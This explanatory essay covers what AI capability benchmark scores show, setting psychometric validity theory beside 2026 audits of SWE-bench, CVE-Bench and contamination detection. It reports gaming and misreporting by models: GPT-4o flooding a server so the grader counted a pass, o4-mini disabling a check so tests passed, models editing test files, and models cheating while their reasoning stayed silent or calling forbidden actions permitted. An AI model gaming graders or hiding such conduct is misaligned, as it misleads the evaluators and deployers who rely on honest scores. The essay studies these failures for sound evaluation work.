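# What AI capability evaluations measure when models can take shortcuts

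## How a test score becomes a claim about ability

A capability evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of running an AI system on them and a scoring rule. People use it to infer what the system can do. AI companies publish the results when they release a model, government institutes run their own evaluations, and forecasters treat the scores as signs of progress. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) lists deployment and safety decisions among the things that depend on evaluations.

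Claims based on a test score are nearly always about something outside the test. Exam marks raise the same problem, which psychologists and educators have worked on for about a century. Their central concept is validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score. Validity is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, so a score that supports a modest claim well may be poor evidence for a bolder one.

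### One coding task

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks based on real bug reports in open-source Python projects. One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. According to the bug report, Django's login code should not query the database when nobody has supplied a username. Django's developers fixed this with two lines of code that made the function stop early if the username or password was missing.

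OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The AI system receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. A program then applies the change and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group already passed and should still pass. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

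A language model produces only text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and repeated turns. Through the scaffold, the model can open a file, edit it, run a command, see the result and continue. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines the other terms. A trial is one attempt at a task, and the transcript is the full record of that attempt, including tool calls and reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial, and the grader is the logic that scores the attempt. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together, so the score measures their combined performance.

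Suppose a system passes 80% of the tasks, about the level the best models had reached by early 2026. This means that for 400 of 500 bug reports, with one scaffold and under one set of conditions, the system produced a code change after which certain tests passed. We can infer from this that the system can repair software only if passing the tests means the bug is gone, the 500 old bugs in Python projects resemble the repairs the claim is about, and the system found and fixed the bugs in a way that would also work on bugs nobody has fixed yet.

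It is easy to infer ability from a test result without noticing the inference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained the scoring by stating that an edit solves the issue if the tests for the bug pass. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because its own audit had found many tests that failed correct fixes.

### Constructs and validity

For much of the early twentieth century, testers judged a test by its correlation with an outside result, such as later job performance. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1946 view that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. This approach works when the outside result is what the tester wants to measure, but it doesn't work for anxiety or intelligence, because no single outside result is equivalent to either.

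In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations. The test might measure academic ambition instead, in which case scores should correlate with students' vocational aims. If further studies find almost no such correlation, the ambition explanation becomes less likely. If the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, the anxiety explanation becomes more likely. The method is to work out what else would be true under each explanation and then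 check whether it is.

The professional test standards of 1954 listed four types of validity, one for each purpose of testing. Theorists spent the following decades merging them. Shepard quotes Cronbach's 1971 remark that one validates "an interpretation of data arising from a specified procedure", and adds that the procedure includes how examinees prepared and how testers gave the test. For an AI system, the procedure would include the training data, the scaffold and whether the system had internet access during the run.

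Samuel Messick gave the best-known account of the merged view in a 1989 chapter. He restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), which defines validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it. Messick included the social consequences of testing in that judgement, though other theorists dispute that they belong there.

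Messick also used the word "score" broadly enough to cover groups, environments and objects as well as persons, so the framework is not limited to human examinees. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares benchmarks with psychological tests. Both have test items, test-takers, a measure of error and an overall score, but psychology has a far more mature theory of what the scores mean. Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account over its later rivals, but concedes that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. "Reasoning" in a model might relate to memory or knowledge quite differently from reasoning in a person.

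The current reference work for testers is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations publish it jointly, one each for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The 2014 edition, quoted in a NISS presentation (2015), ties validity to the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Sireci and Padilla explain how testers use the five sources of evidence in the *Standards* to build a case for an interpretation. The right-hand column below applies these sources to the claim about repairing software.

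| Source of evidence | What it concerns | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the tasks cover the ability | Whether old bugs in Python projects resemble the repairs that programmers need |
| Response processes | How test-takers arrive at their answers | Whether the system traced the fault or copied a published fix |
| Internal structure | How results on parts of the test relate to each other | Whether success on related kinds of bug goes together as one would expect |
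| Relations to other variables | Whether scores agree with other measures | Whether project maintainers would accept the fixes |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the score | Whether a firm that picks a system by its score gets the help it expected |

### What can go wrong with the score

Messick names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability. Messick thought both affected every assessment, so the practical question is how much each affects a given test.

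Cronbach and Meehl's paper contains a human example of underrepresentation. A psychiatrist rated a rather easygoing patient as compulsively rigid, swayed by seeing him straighten a crooked desk blotter. Rigidity covers a wide range of behaviour, and the interview sampled only a small part of it. A test that looks for people who count the dots in a drawing samples another small part, and may be no worse a measure than the psychiatrist's rating.

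In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted. After METR scaled its results by that figure, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

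Some of the rejected changes were badly written and some broke other code, which the tests checked poorly or not at all. Bad style counts against the score if the claim is that the system writes changes a project can use, but not if the claim is only that it can fix a reported bug. METR notes that the systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise, so the result does not show a fixed limit on what they can do.

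Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick calls the first case irrelevant difficulty and the second irrelevant easiness. A chemistry exam with long, dense questions is irrelevantly difficult for a weak reader who knows the chemistry. The counterpart in AI is a bad test that rejects a correct fix. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A system that solves the problem with a differently named function fails on an import error before the tests can check whether its solution works.

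OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, most often because the tests were too strict in this way. That percentage does not carry over to all 500 tasks, because the audit covered only those that o3 had trouble with. Still, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, would be very hard or impossible for a capable system to pass without shortcuts. On those figures, a system that takes no shortcuts could not score much above the low eighties.

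Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. Messick gives the examples of a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test and a musician who has already practised the piece set for sight-reading. The most common case with AI systems is a leaked answer. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.2 model the identifier of the Django login task and a fragment of the bug report, the model reproduced the developers' fix, including the exact condition in the new line, so a pass on that task is weak evidence that the model can diagnose a fault.

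Prior exposure is not always a defect, though. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score reflects a real gain, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, training a model on thousands of bug fixes may well make it better at fixing bugs, but training it on the 500 in the test raises its score whether or not it gets better at fixing other bugs.

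A single benchmark score can include both errors that understate a model's ability and errors that overstate it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions, and others passed incomplete ones. The pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. OpenAI's review pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch. Others may come from systems that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

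### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to score well that the evaluator did not intend and that would not be available, or would not count as success, in the setting the claim is about. Shortcuts are a source of irrelevant easiness, meaning they make a test easier in ways unrelated to the ability it should measure. This definition follows Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), a study from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and its implementation.

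CAISI found an example in its own records. OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known software flaw by sending a request designed to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, the model flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. Any flood of traffic might have had the same effect, so the pass is almost no evidence of skill at exploiting flaws.

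NIST's *Background*, a companion page to the CAISI study, sets aside whether the model knew its approach was not allowed and whether it broke an explicit rule. The measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so a pass by flooding is equally uninformative whether the model misread the task or understood it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a definition closer to rule-breaking, counting actions that are out of scope or that the rules forbid. When AISI later asked models about such actions, the models called them wrong less than half the time and often maintained that they were permitted, possibly from genuine misunderstanding. These answers can help someone decide whether to trust a model with real systems, but they don't correct the score. Rule-breaking can also leave a score unchanged. CAISI saw models edit test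 files, but the grader later restored the files to their original state. Those attempts are still evidence about the models' conduct.

The definition includes the setting because unintended solutions are sometimes good ones. In a simulated airline task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. If the claim is about helping customers, this is irrelevant difficulty, but an airline that wants its policy enforced might agree with the grader. Likewise, a programmer at work may read documentation online, so a system that does so in a test is not taking a shortcut. Copying a fix that was written after the bug was reported is a shortcut, because a programmer working on the bug would not have that fix yet.

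Shortcuts come in three kinds:

- Training contamination: test items or their answers were in the data on which the developer trained the model.
- Answer lookup: the system finds the answer while the test is running, for example on the web or in leftover files. CAISI calls this solution contamination.
- Grader gaming: the system satisfies the automatic scoring rule without doing the task, as GPT-4o did with the server.

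All three also distort comparisons. A model that keeps to the evaluator's intent can end up below a weaker one that does not.

### Why the route to the answer matters

In another of CAISI's cases, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked to fix a bug in which an internal check failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model instead disabled the check, the tests passed, and the result counted the same as a real repair in the score.

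Messick held that a validity case can omit any one form of evidence if the rest is convincing. Evidence about response processes is harder to omit when models can take shortcuts, because the other forms of evidence become much less convincing at the same time. Experts who review test content look at the tasks, and o4-mini's task was reasonable. Agreement with other tests may be spurious. Shepard repeats an example in which workers' arm length predicted their packing speed only because of how far the testers had seated them from the materials. Two public benchmarks with answers online could similarly agree because both reward systems that search well.

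Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people work. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. Researchers who study human test-takers ask them to think aloud or record their eye movements. Evaluators of AI agents have a fuller record, the transcript, which lists every command the system ran. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI, which had far too many transcripts to read by hand, used language models to score them against a list of known cheating risks. Human reviewers then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up answers in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the crashed server, they succeeded by cheating in 4.8%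 of runs. These figures are lower bounds, but they suggest that the amount by which cheating distorts scores varies a good deal from one test to another.

The record of a model's actions is more reliable than the model's own account of them. AISI found that models often cheated with no mention of it in their written reasoning. Recalling a fix from memory is even harder to detect, because it requires no suspicious command. Occasionally the reasoning includes evidence of recall. On another Django task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that a certain parameter had been added in version 4.1 or 4.2, which was not in the bug report. More often, a model that remembers the fix probably opens the right file and makes the right edit, and its transcript looks much like that of a model that worked the problem out.

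## Stating exactly what the score is supposed to show

Whether a remembered fix counts against a system depends on what the score is supposed to show. If the claim is only that the system can produce working fixes for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, it doesn't matter whether the system remembered them. If the claim is that the system can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, a remembered fix is no evidence for it. Evaluators who haven't written down their claim cannot tell which case applies, and they may be tempted to decide after seeing the score.

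### What a testable claim contains

A claim is testable if someone could describe a result that would count against it. "The model is good at coding" is not testable in this sense, because its defenders can reconcile it with almost any score. A usable claim has five parts:

- System: the model version, the scaffold, the tools and the budget, meaning how much computation, time or money the system may spend on each task.
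- Tasks: the kind of task the claim covers, including tasks that are not in the test.
- Conditions: what help and information the system has, and which ways of passing would not count.
- Reliability: how often the system succeeds, and in how many attempts.
- Decision: what someone will do differently if the claim is true.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, propose a similar form called an Evaluation Card. Evaluators use it to state what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks draw on separable skills, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible assumptions. The conditions held fixed need particular care with AI systems, whose scores can change with the wording of a question, the prompt around it or the sampling settings.

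The claim should include the decision because the decision determines how much evidence is enough. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same claim and the same evidence can justify going ahead in one setting and stopping in another. A claim about reasoning needs much stronger support if a hospital will use the system to prioritise patients than if someone will use it to play puzzle games. The paper recommends that the people involved agree at the outset on how much risk they will accept.

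Some uses of a benchmark don't need all this. A developer who compares two versions of a model on the same test may only want to know which to keep working on. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but note that people often reuse the scores for claims about safety or general progress without revisiting the assumptions behind them.

Benchmark papers often don't fully state what their scores are supposed to show. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of the papers with a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4%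 offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their mean agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers presumably find it harder to agree on whether a definition is "contested" than on whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at these conferences, so it doesn't show how well companies state the claims behind their own safety tests.

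When nobody agrees on what a term means, Bean and colleagues recommend in their review stating what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. This is especially useful where shortcuts are possible. An evaluator can include such an exclusion in the conditions of a claim without a complete theory of reasoning.

### One score and three claims

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a system 40 tasks, each requiring it to break into a test server through a publicly announced software flaw. The system gets one attempt at each task and passes 10. It fails all 12 tasks that require combining several flaws in one attack.

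Readers can make very different claims based on the same score. One reports that the system solved 10 of the 40 tasks. A security firm concludes that the system can do this kind of work without human help, and considers using it to test clients' servers. The model's developer concludes that the system cannot carry out attacks that combine several flaws and is therefore safe to release.

| Part of the claim | "It solved these tasks" | "It can do this kind of work unaided" | "It cannot do this dangerous thing" |
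|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model and scaffold in the test | The model and scaffold the firm would use | The model with any scaffold, tools and budget an attacker could plausibly obtain |
| Tasks | These 40 | Announced flaws for which nobody has published an attack | Attacks that combine several flaws |
| Conditions | Those of the test | No human help; public documentation allowed | Whatever help and information an attacker would have |
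| Reliability | 10 passes, one attempt each | Success on at least one flaw in five at the first attempt | Almost no chance of even one success in, say, 50 attempts |
| Decision | None beyond the report | Whether the firm uses the system | Whether the developer releases the model without further safeguards |

Suppose the transcripts show that two of the passes came from flooding the server until it crashed, and two from copying attacks published online. The grader recorded 10 passes, but the system solved at most eight tasks, because crashing a server is not breaking into it. The copied attacks worked, so they can count as solutions to those two tasks. But they are not evidence that the system can exploit flaws with no published attack, which are the ones the firm cares about. That leaves six relevant successes out of 40, or 15%, below the firm's threshold of one in five.

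The firm's claim was weakly supported even before anyone read the transcripts. If the 40 tasks were a random sample of the flaws the firm will meet, 10 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%, and the lower end is below the threshold. The tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample.

The developer's inability claim is based on the model's failures, so shortcuts are less of a danger to it. They can still cause a false alarm if the grader mistakes a crashed server for a successful combined attack. The greater danger is weak elicitation, the failure to get the model's best performance. The model may have failed because the scaffold lacked a tool, the budget ran out or the model refused to attack a server. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully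 showing it. The developer infers a lack of competence from a lack of performance, and that inference is unsound if any of these causes explains the failure.

Because of chance, 12 failures in 12 tasks are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 22% on tasks of that kind. An attacker may not need a high rate, since a system that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues repeated the trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the model seldom produced. The model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to do so on any one attempt. That is a poor result for a firm that wants dependable work, but it should worry someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability.

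A model from educational testing puts the two kinds of error side by side. Jo and Wilson include it among several theories that evaluators could adopt. It assigns each task a slip probability, *s*, and a guess probability, *g*:

- P(pass, given the required skills) = 1 − *s*
- P(pass, without the required skills) = *g*

A system that has the skills still fails with probability *s* (a "slip"), and one that lacks them still passes with probability *g* (a "guess"), whether by luck or by a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the skills by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a failure multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*).

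If *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 18, and a failure cuts them to about a tenth. If shortcuts then raise *g* to 0.45, a pass only doubles the odds, so it is much weaker evidence of ability. If *g* stays at 0.05 but weak elicitation raises *s* to 0.6, a failure reduces the odds only to about 63% of their value before the test, so it is poor evidence of inability.

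Multiplying these factors together across all 40 tasks would be a mistake, because it assumes that errors on different tasks are independent once the system's skills are known. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate such assumptions. For example, a single broken tool in the scaffold could cause all 12 failures on the combined attacks. The evaluator would then have observed the same fault 12 times and learned very little about the model.

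### When using a tool is part of the ability

The claim also determines whether a tool is a legitimate aid or a source of shortcuts. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was meant to test reasoning. Because a model could reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues approve of the aim but would build the calculator into the benchmark, or let the model answer with an expression for the scorer to calculate. Otherwise two models might get different scores only because one evaluator supplied a calculator and another did not.

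If a score is supposed to show that a model can do arithmetic without aids, giving the model a calculator would invalidate the test. But banning calculators does not guarantee a good test of arithmetic. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans them, but its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not show that a model can handle large numbers.

Web search needs a further condition because the web may contain the answer itself, as well as information that helps work it out. Searching is legitimate if the job described in the claim allows it and the answer would already be online when someone did that job.

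Whether a search counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a system is working on a copy of Django that has a bug, and it finds the developers' published fix. That fix should not have been available if the claim is that the system can diagnose and repair new faults. But if the claim is that it can keep a company's website running, a competent engineer would also find and install the published fix, and a system that wrote its own repair instead might be worse at the job.

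A research assistant that finds and cites a published measurement has done what a user would want, but one that copies the benchmark's answer key has used something that no user's question comes with. An evaluator whose claim covers both real questions with published answers and real questions without them should report the two separately. Otherwise, a high score on the questions that only require search could hide a low score on the rest.

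When the claim is that a model cannot do something, the rule often means giving the system more access. Attackers can read published attacks, so a test without web access cannot show that a model is unable to help them exploit well-known flaws. If the claim is about undiscovered flaws, no published attack would exist, so a system that copies one in the test gives no evidence about whether it can find new flaws. In either case, the evaluator should decide what is allowed before running the test.

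### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. We can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, but not a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about and, if not, whether getting from the score to the claim requires an inference about a construct.

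They apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it. The narrowest claim is that a system can accurately answer questions of this type. That requires content validity, meaning that the questions cover the subjects properly, and external validity, meaning that the result carries over to other settings. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which gives the claim some initial support. A broader claim, that the system can answer specialised scientific questions in general, also requires criterion validity. For example, GPQA scores should predict results on real graduate examinations, but the GPQA paper does not make this kind of comparison.

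The broadest claim, that a high score shows general reasoning, also needs construct validity. The test should reflect the parts that make up reasoning, and its scores should agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of other things, such as memorised scientific knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues find this evidence missing or incomplete for GPQA, but they do not conclude that the test is useless, since it may still support a well-defined claim about answering science questions.

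Their scheme is too lenient in treating criterion and construct validity as trivially satisfied when the test directly measures what the claim is about. Leaked answers can undermine even such a narrow claim. A system that has memorised the GPQA answers will answer those questions accurately but may fail on new ones by the same writers. Checking external validity should reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator tries new questions rather than assuming they would give the same result.

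Evaluators also have to decide how to combine answers into an estimate of ability. Jo and Wilson argue that every score presupposes a theory of capability, even if nobody states it. The usual practice, averaging correct answers, treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which is common in educational testing, instead estimates underlying ability by accounting for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

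In a test of seven openly available language models on eight kinds of task, with several wordings of each question, the two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two of the tasks received a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. Applied to the same answers, two theories that divide ability into separate skills also gave mostly similar estimates, but they differed markedly on social reasoning. The theory that included world knowledge as a separate skill gave much higher estimates, because some of the wrong answers could be attributed to missing knowledge.

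This is a good reason to publish the theory alongside the score, but it does not establish which theory is correct, and Jo and Wilson do not claim to know. A more elaborate theory also will not remove a shortcut by itself. In item response theory, a correct answer to a hard question counts as strong evidence of high ability, so a few leaked answers to hard questions could raise the estimate considerably.

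### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what would make any of these claims valid. Cronbach and Meehl held that saying scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network, which links constructs to each other and to things we can observe. In their view, a test measures a construct if its scores behave as the network predicts.

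This account is appealing because it needs no perfect standard to begin with. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged it by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with those judgements. They then found that it gave more regular results than touch, such as steady melting points, and physicists eventually explained why. No one now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Tests of machine abilities could perhaps improve in the same way on the rough human judgements they start from.

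Freiesleben defends the network account for language models. He would begin with an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is made up of narrower tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. Researchers would build a test for each task, then check across many models whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. AI researchers have an advantage because they can give one model hundreds of tests, more than any human volunteer would complete.

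On this account, a shortcut shows up as a break in the expected pattern, such as a very high reasoning score beside a poor score on a closely related test. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for such a break: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. A shortcut that raises scores on all the related tests together is harder to detect, because the correlations may still look just as the theory predicts. Conversely, a mismatch may only mean that a theory of human abilities does not fit language models.

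The argument-based account, which Messick proposed and Michael Kane later refined, starts from the inference someone wants to draw from a score. Evaluators state the claim and the assumptions behind it, then check how well the evidence supports each assumption. They don't have to decide whether a machine really reasons. Modest claims rest on fewer assumptions, so they take less work to support. A shortcut gives evaluators a reason to doubt a particular assumption, such as that passing the grader means doing the task. They can investigate that assumption and keep the part of the claim that the evidence still supports.

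Freiesleben objects that this account covers so much, including the consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity has been established. Freiesleben also objects that it offers little help in working out what a term like "reasoning" means, and Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The account is also hard to apply to AI systems in practice, because the strength of the argument depends on the list of assumptions, and models sometimes find ways to pass that the evaluator had not thought to list.

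*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects both approaches and proposes a simpler one, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity is then a property of the test, whereas Messick and the professional *Standards* treat it as a property of an interpretation of the score. Correlation is not enough on this view, as Shepard's example of the packers' arm length illustrates.

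Shortcuts are easiest to judge under this account. If one model outscores another because it has seen the answers, the difference in scores does not measure a difference in ability, even if it predicts something useful. Researchers can test for a shortcut by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the score falls.

The difficulty with the causal account is that it requires the attribute to exist. Freiesleben asks what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but have not convincingly identified one for anything as broad as reasoning. Defining the ability as the behaviour itself gives up the causal claim, because good behaviour on one kind of task does not cause good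 behaviour on another. The resulting position is close to the network account.

Freiesleben's case for starting with a network is persuasive for a broad claim about reasoning, because without a network it is unclear what the claim means. For the narrower problem of shortcuts, the causal question is the most useful, because an evaluator can ask what produced a particular pass without deciding whether reasoning exists inside the model. The evaluator can then use the argument-based account to record the answer and how it affects the claim. In the invented example, the evaluator could block the pages that the system copied attacks from and rerun those two tasks. This check would not be available if the system had instead memorised the attacks during training.

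## Checking whether the model had already seen the answers

People can check whether a model trained on the answers by searching its training data, which few outside the company can access, or by looking for signs in its behavior. Each method misses some forms of contamination, and confirming a leak does not show how much it raised the score.

### How test items get into training data

The simplest way for a model to see a benchmark in advance is for its training data to include exact copies of the test items. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, reproduced word for word. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed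 the error.

Other copies of benchmark questions come from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, describes several ways this happens. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web, online quizzes reuse GSM8K questions, and blogs and papers quote GPQA questions as examples.

Coding benchmarks can leak without anyone copying the benchmark. Each SWE-bench task comes from a fix that a project's developers adopted, and AI companies prefer to train on recent versions of public code, which include the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than 85% of the projects behind them appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, and more than half of the fixes are still in the projects' code. A model that trained on a current copy of Django has seen the login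 code with its two extra lines, though nothing marks them as the answer to a test. Release notes and developers' discussions may also explain what changed and why.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and other models' outputs can remain after a developer deletes every exact copy of a question from the training data. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If an older model memorised an answer, a new model trained on its output can learn that answer in different words.

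### Searching for matching text

The usual search breaks each test item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces, and looks for the same runs in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, uses runs of eight and gives each document an overlap score. Its developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher against any of the 18 benchmarks they report. Matches made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The paper states that the filter will miss paraphrased or translated items.

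Spiesberger and colleagues give an example of a duplicate that a search for long runs of matching text misses because the wording and code are different. MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. A document in Olmo 3's training data contains a function that takes "a list that may contain other lists" and returns all the elements in one flat list, which is the same problem with a solution attached.

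To find such cases, Spiesberger and colleagues converted texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then had a language model judge the closest pairs. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data but only 1% of the much larger pretraining data. They still found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They also ran the filters that several AI developers have published on the confirmed pairs. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

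Some of these pairs are not leaks in the ordinary sense, because the definition includes training problems that are more general than the test item. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a person who has practised it has learned what the item is presumably meant to test. The training experiments are more worrying. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed about the same on a related benchmark. This looks like Gulliksen's useless kind of coaching, which improves the score but not the schoolwork. However, the comparison between the two benchmarks is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related one.

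Accuracy on the unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points when rewritten items made up only four in 10,000 training examples, a rate based on what the search had found. But the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR itself, so the experiment doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated.

An n-gram search that finds no matches is therefore good evidence against copying but little evidence against other kinds of contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) went further than most by deleting every training document that shared a 13-word run with its benchmarks and retraining a model from scratch. It concluded that contamination did not explain an improvement. However, the deletion ruled out only copied text, because the 13-word rule would have left paraphrases in the data.

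### Canary strings and the order of the questions

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in its files so that developers can discard any document containing it from their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the model almost certainly trained on text that included the code. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that benchmark authors put their files behind a password.

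If the model can't complete the canary string, we learn very little about whether it has seen the answers, because they can appear in training data without the canary. Someone who quotes a question in a blog post is unlikely to copy the canary too, and Django's own code never contained one.

Another test uses the order of the questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that the order in a benchmark file is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the same probability to a shuffled version. If the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order, it has seen the file, and the evaluator can calculate how unlikely the result would be by chance. The test cannot detect questions that leaked one at a time or as paraphrases. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many companies don't show to outsiders.

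### Prompting for recall: OpenAI's audit

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can ask it to recite an answer. OpenAI did this in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published on 23 February 2026. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, its description, the developers' fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. OpenAI used another model to rate how much new information about the task the replies contained. Where the evidence looked strong, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

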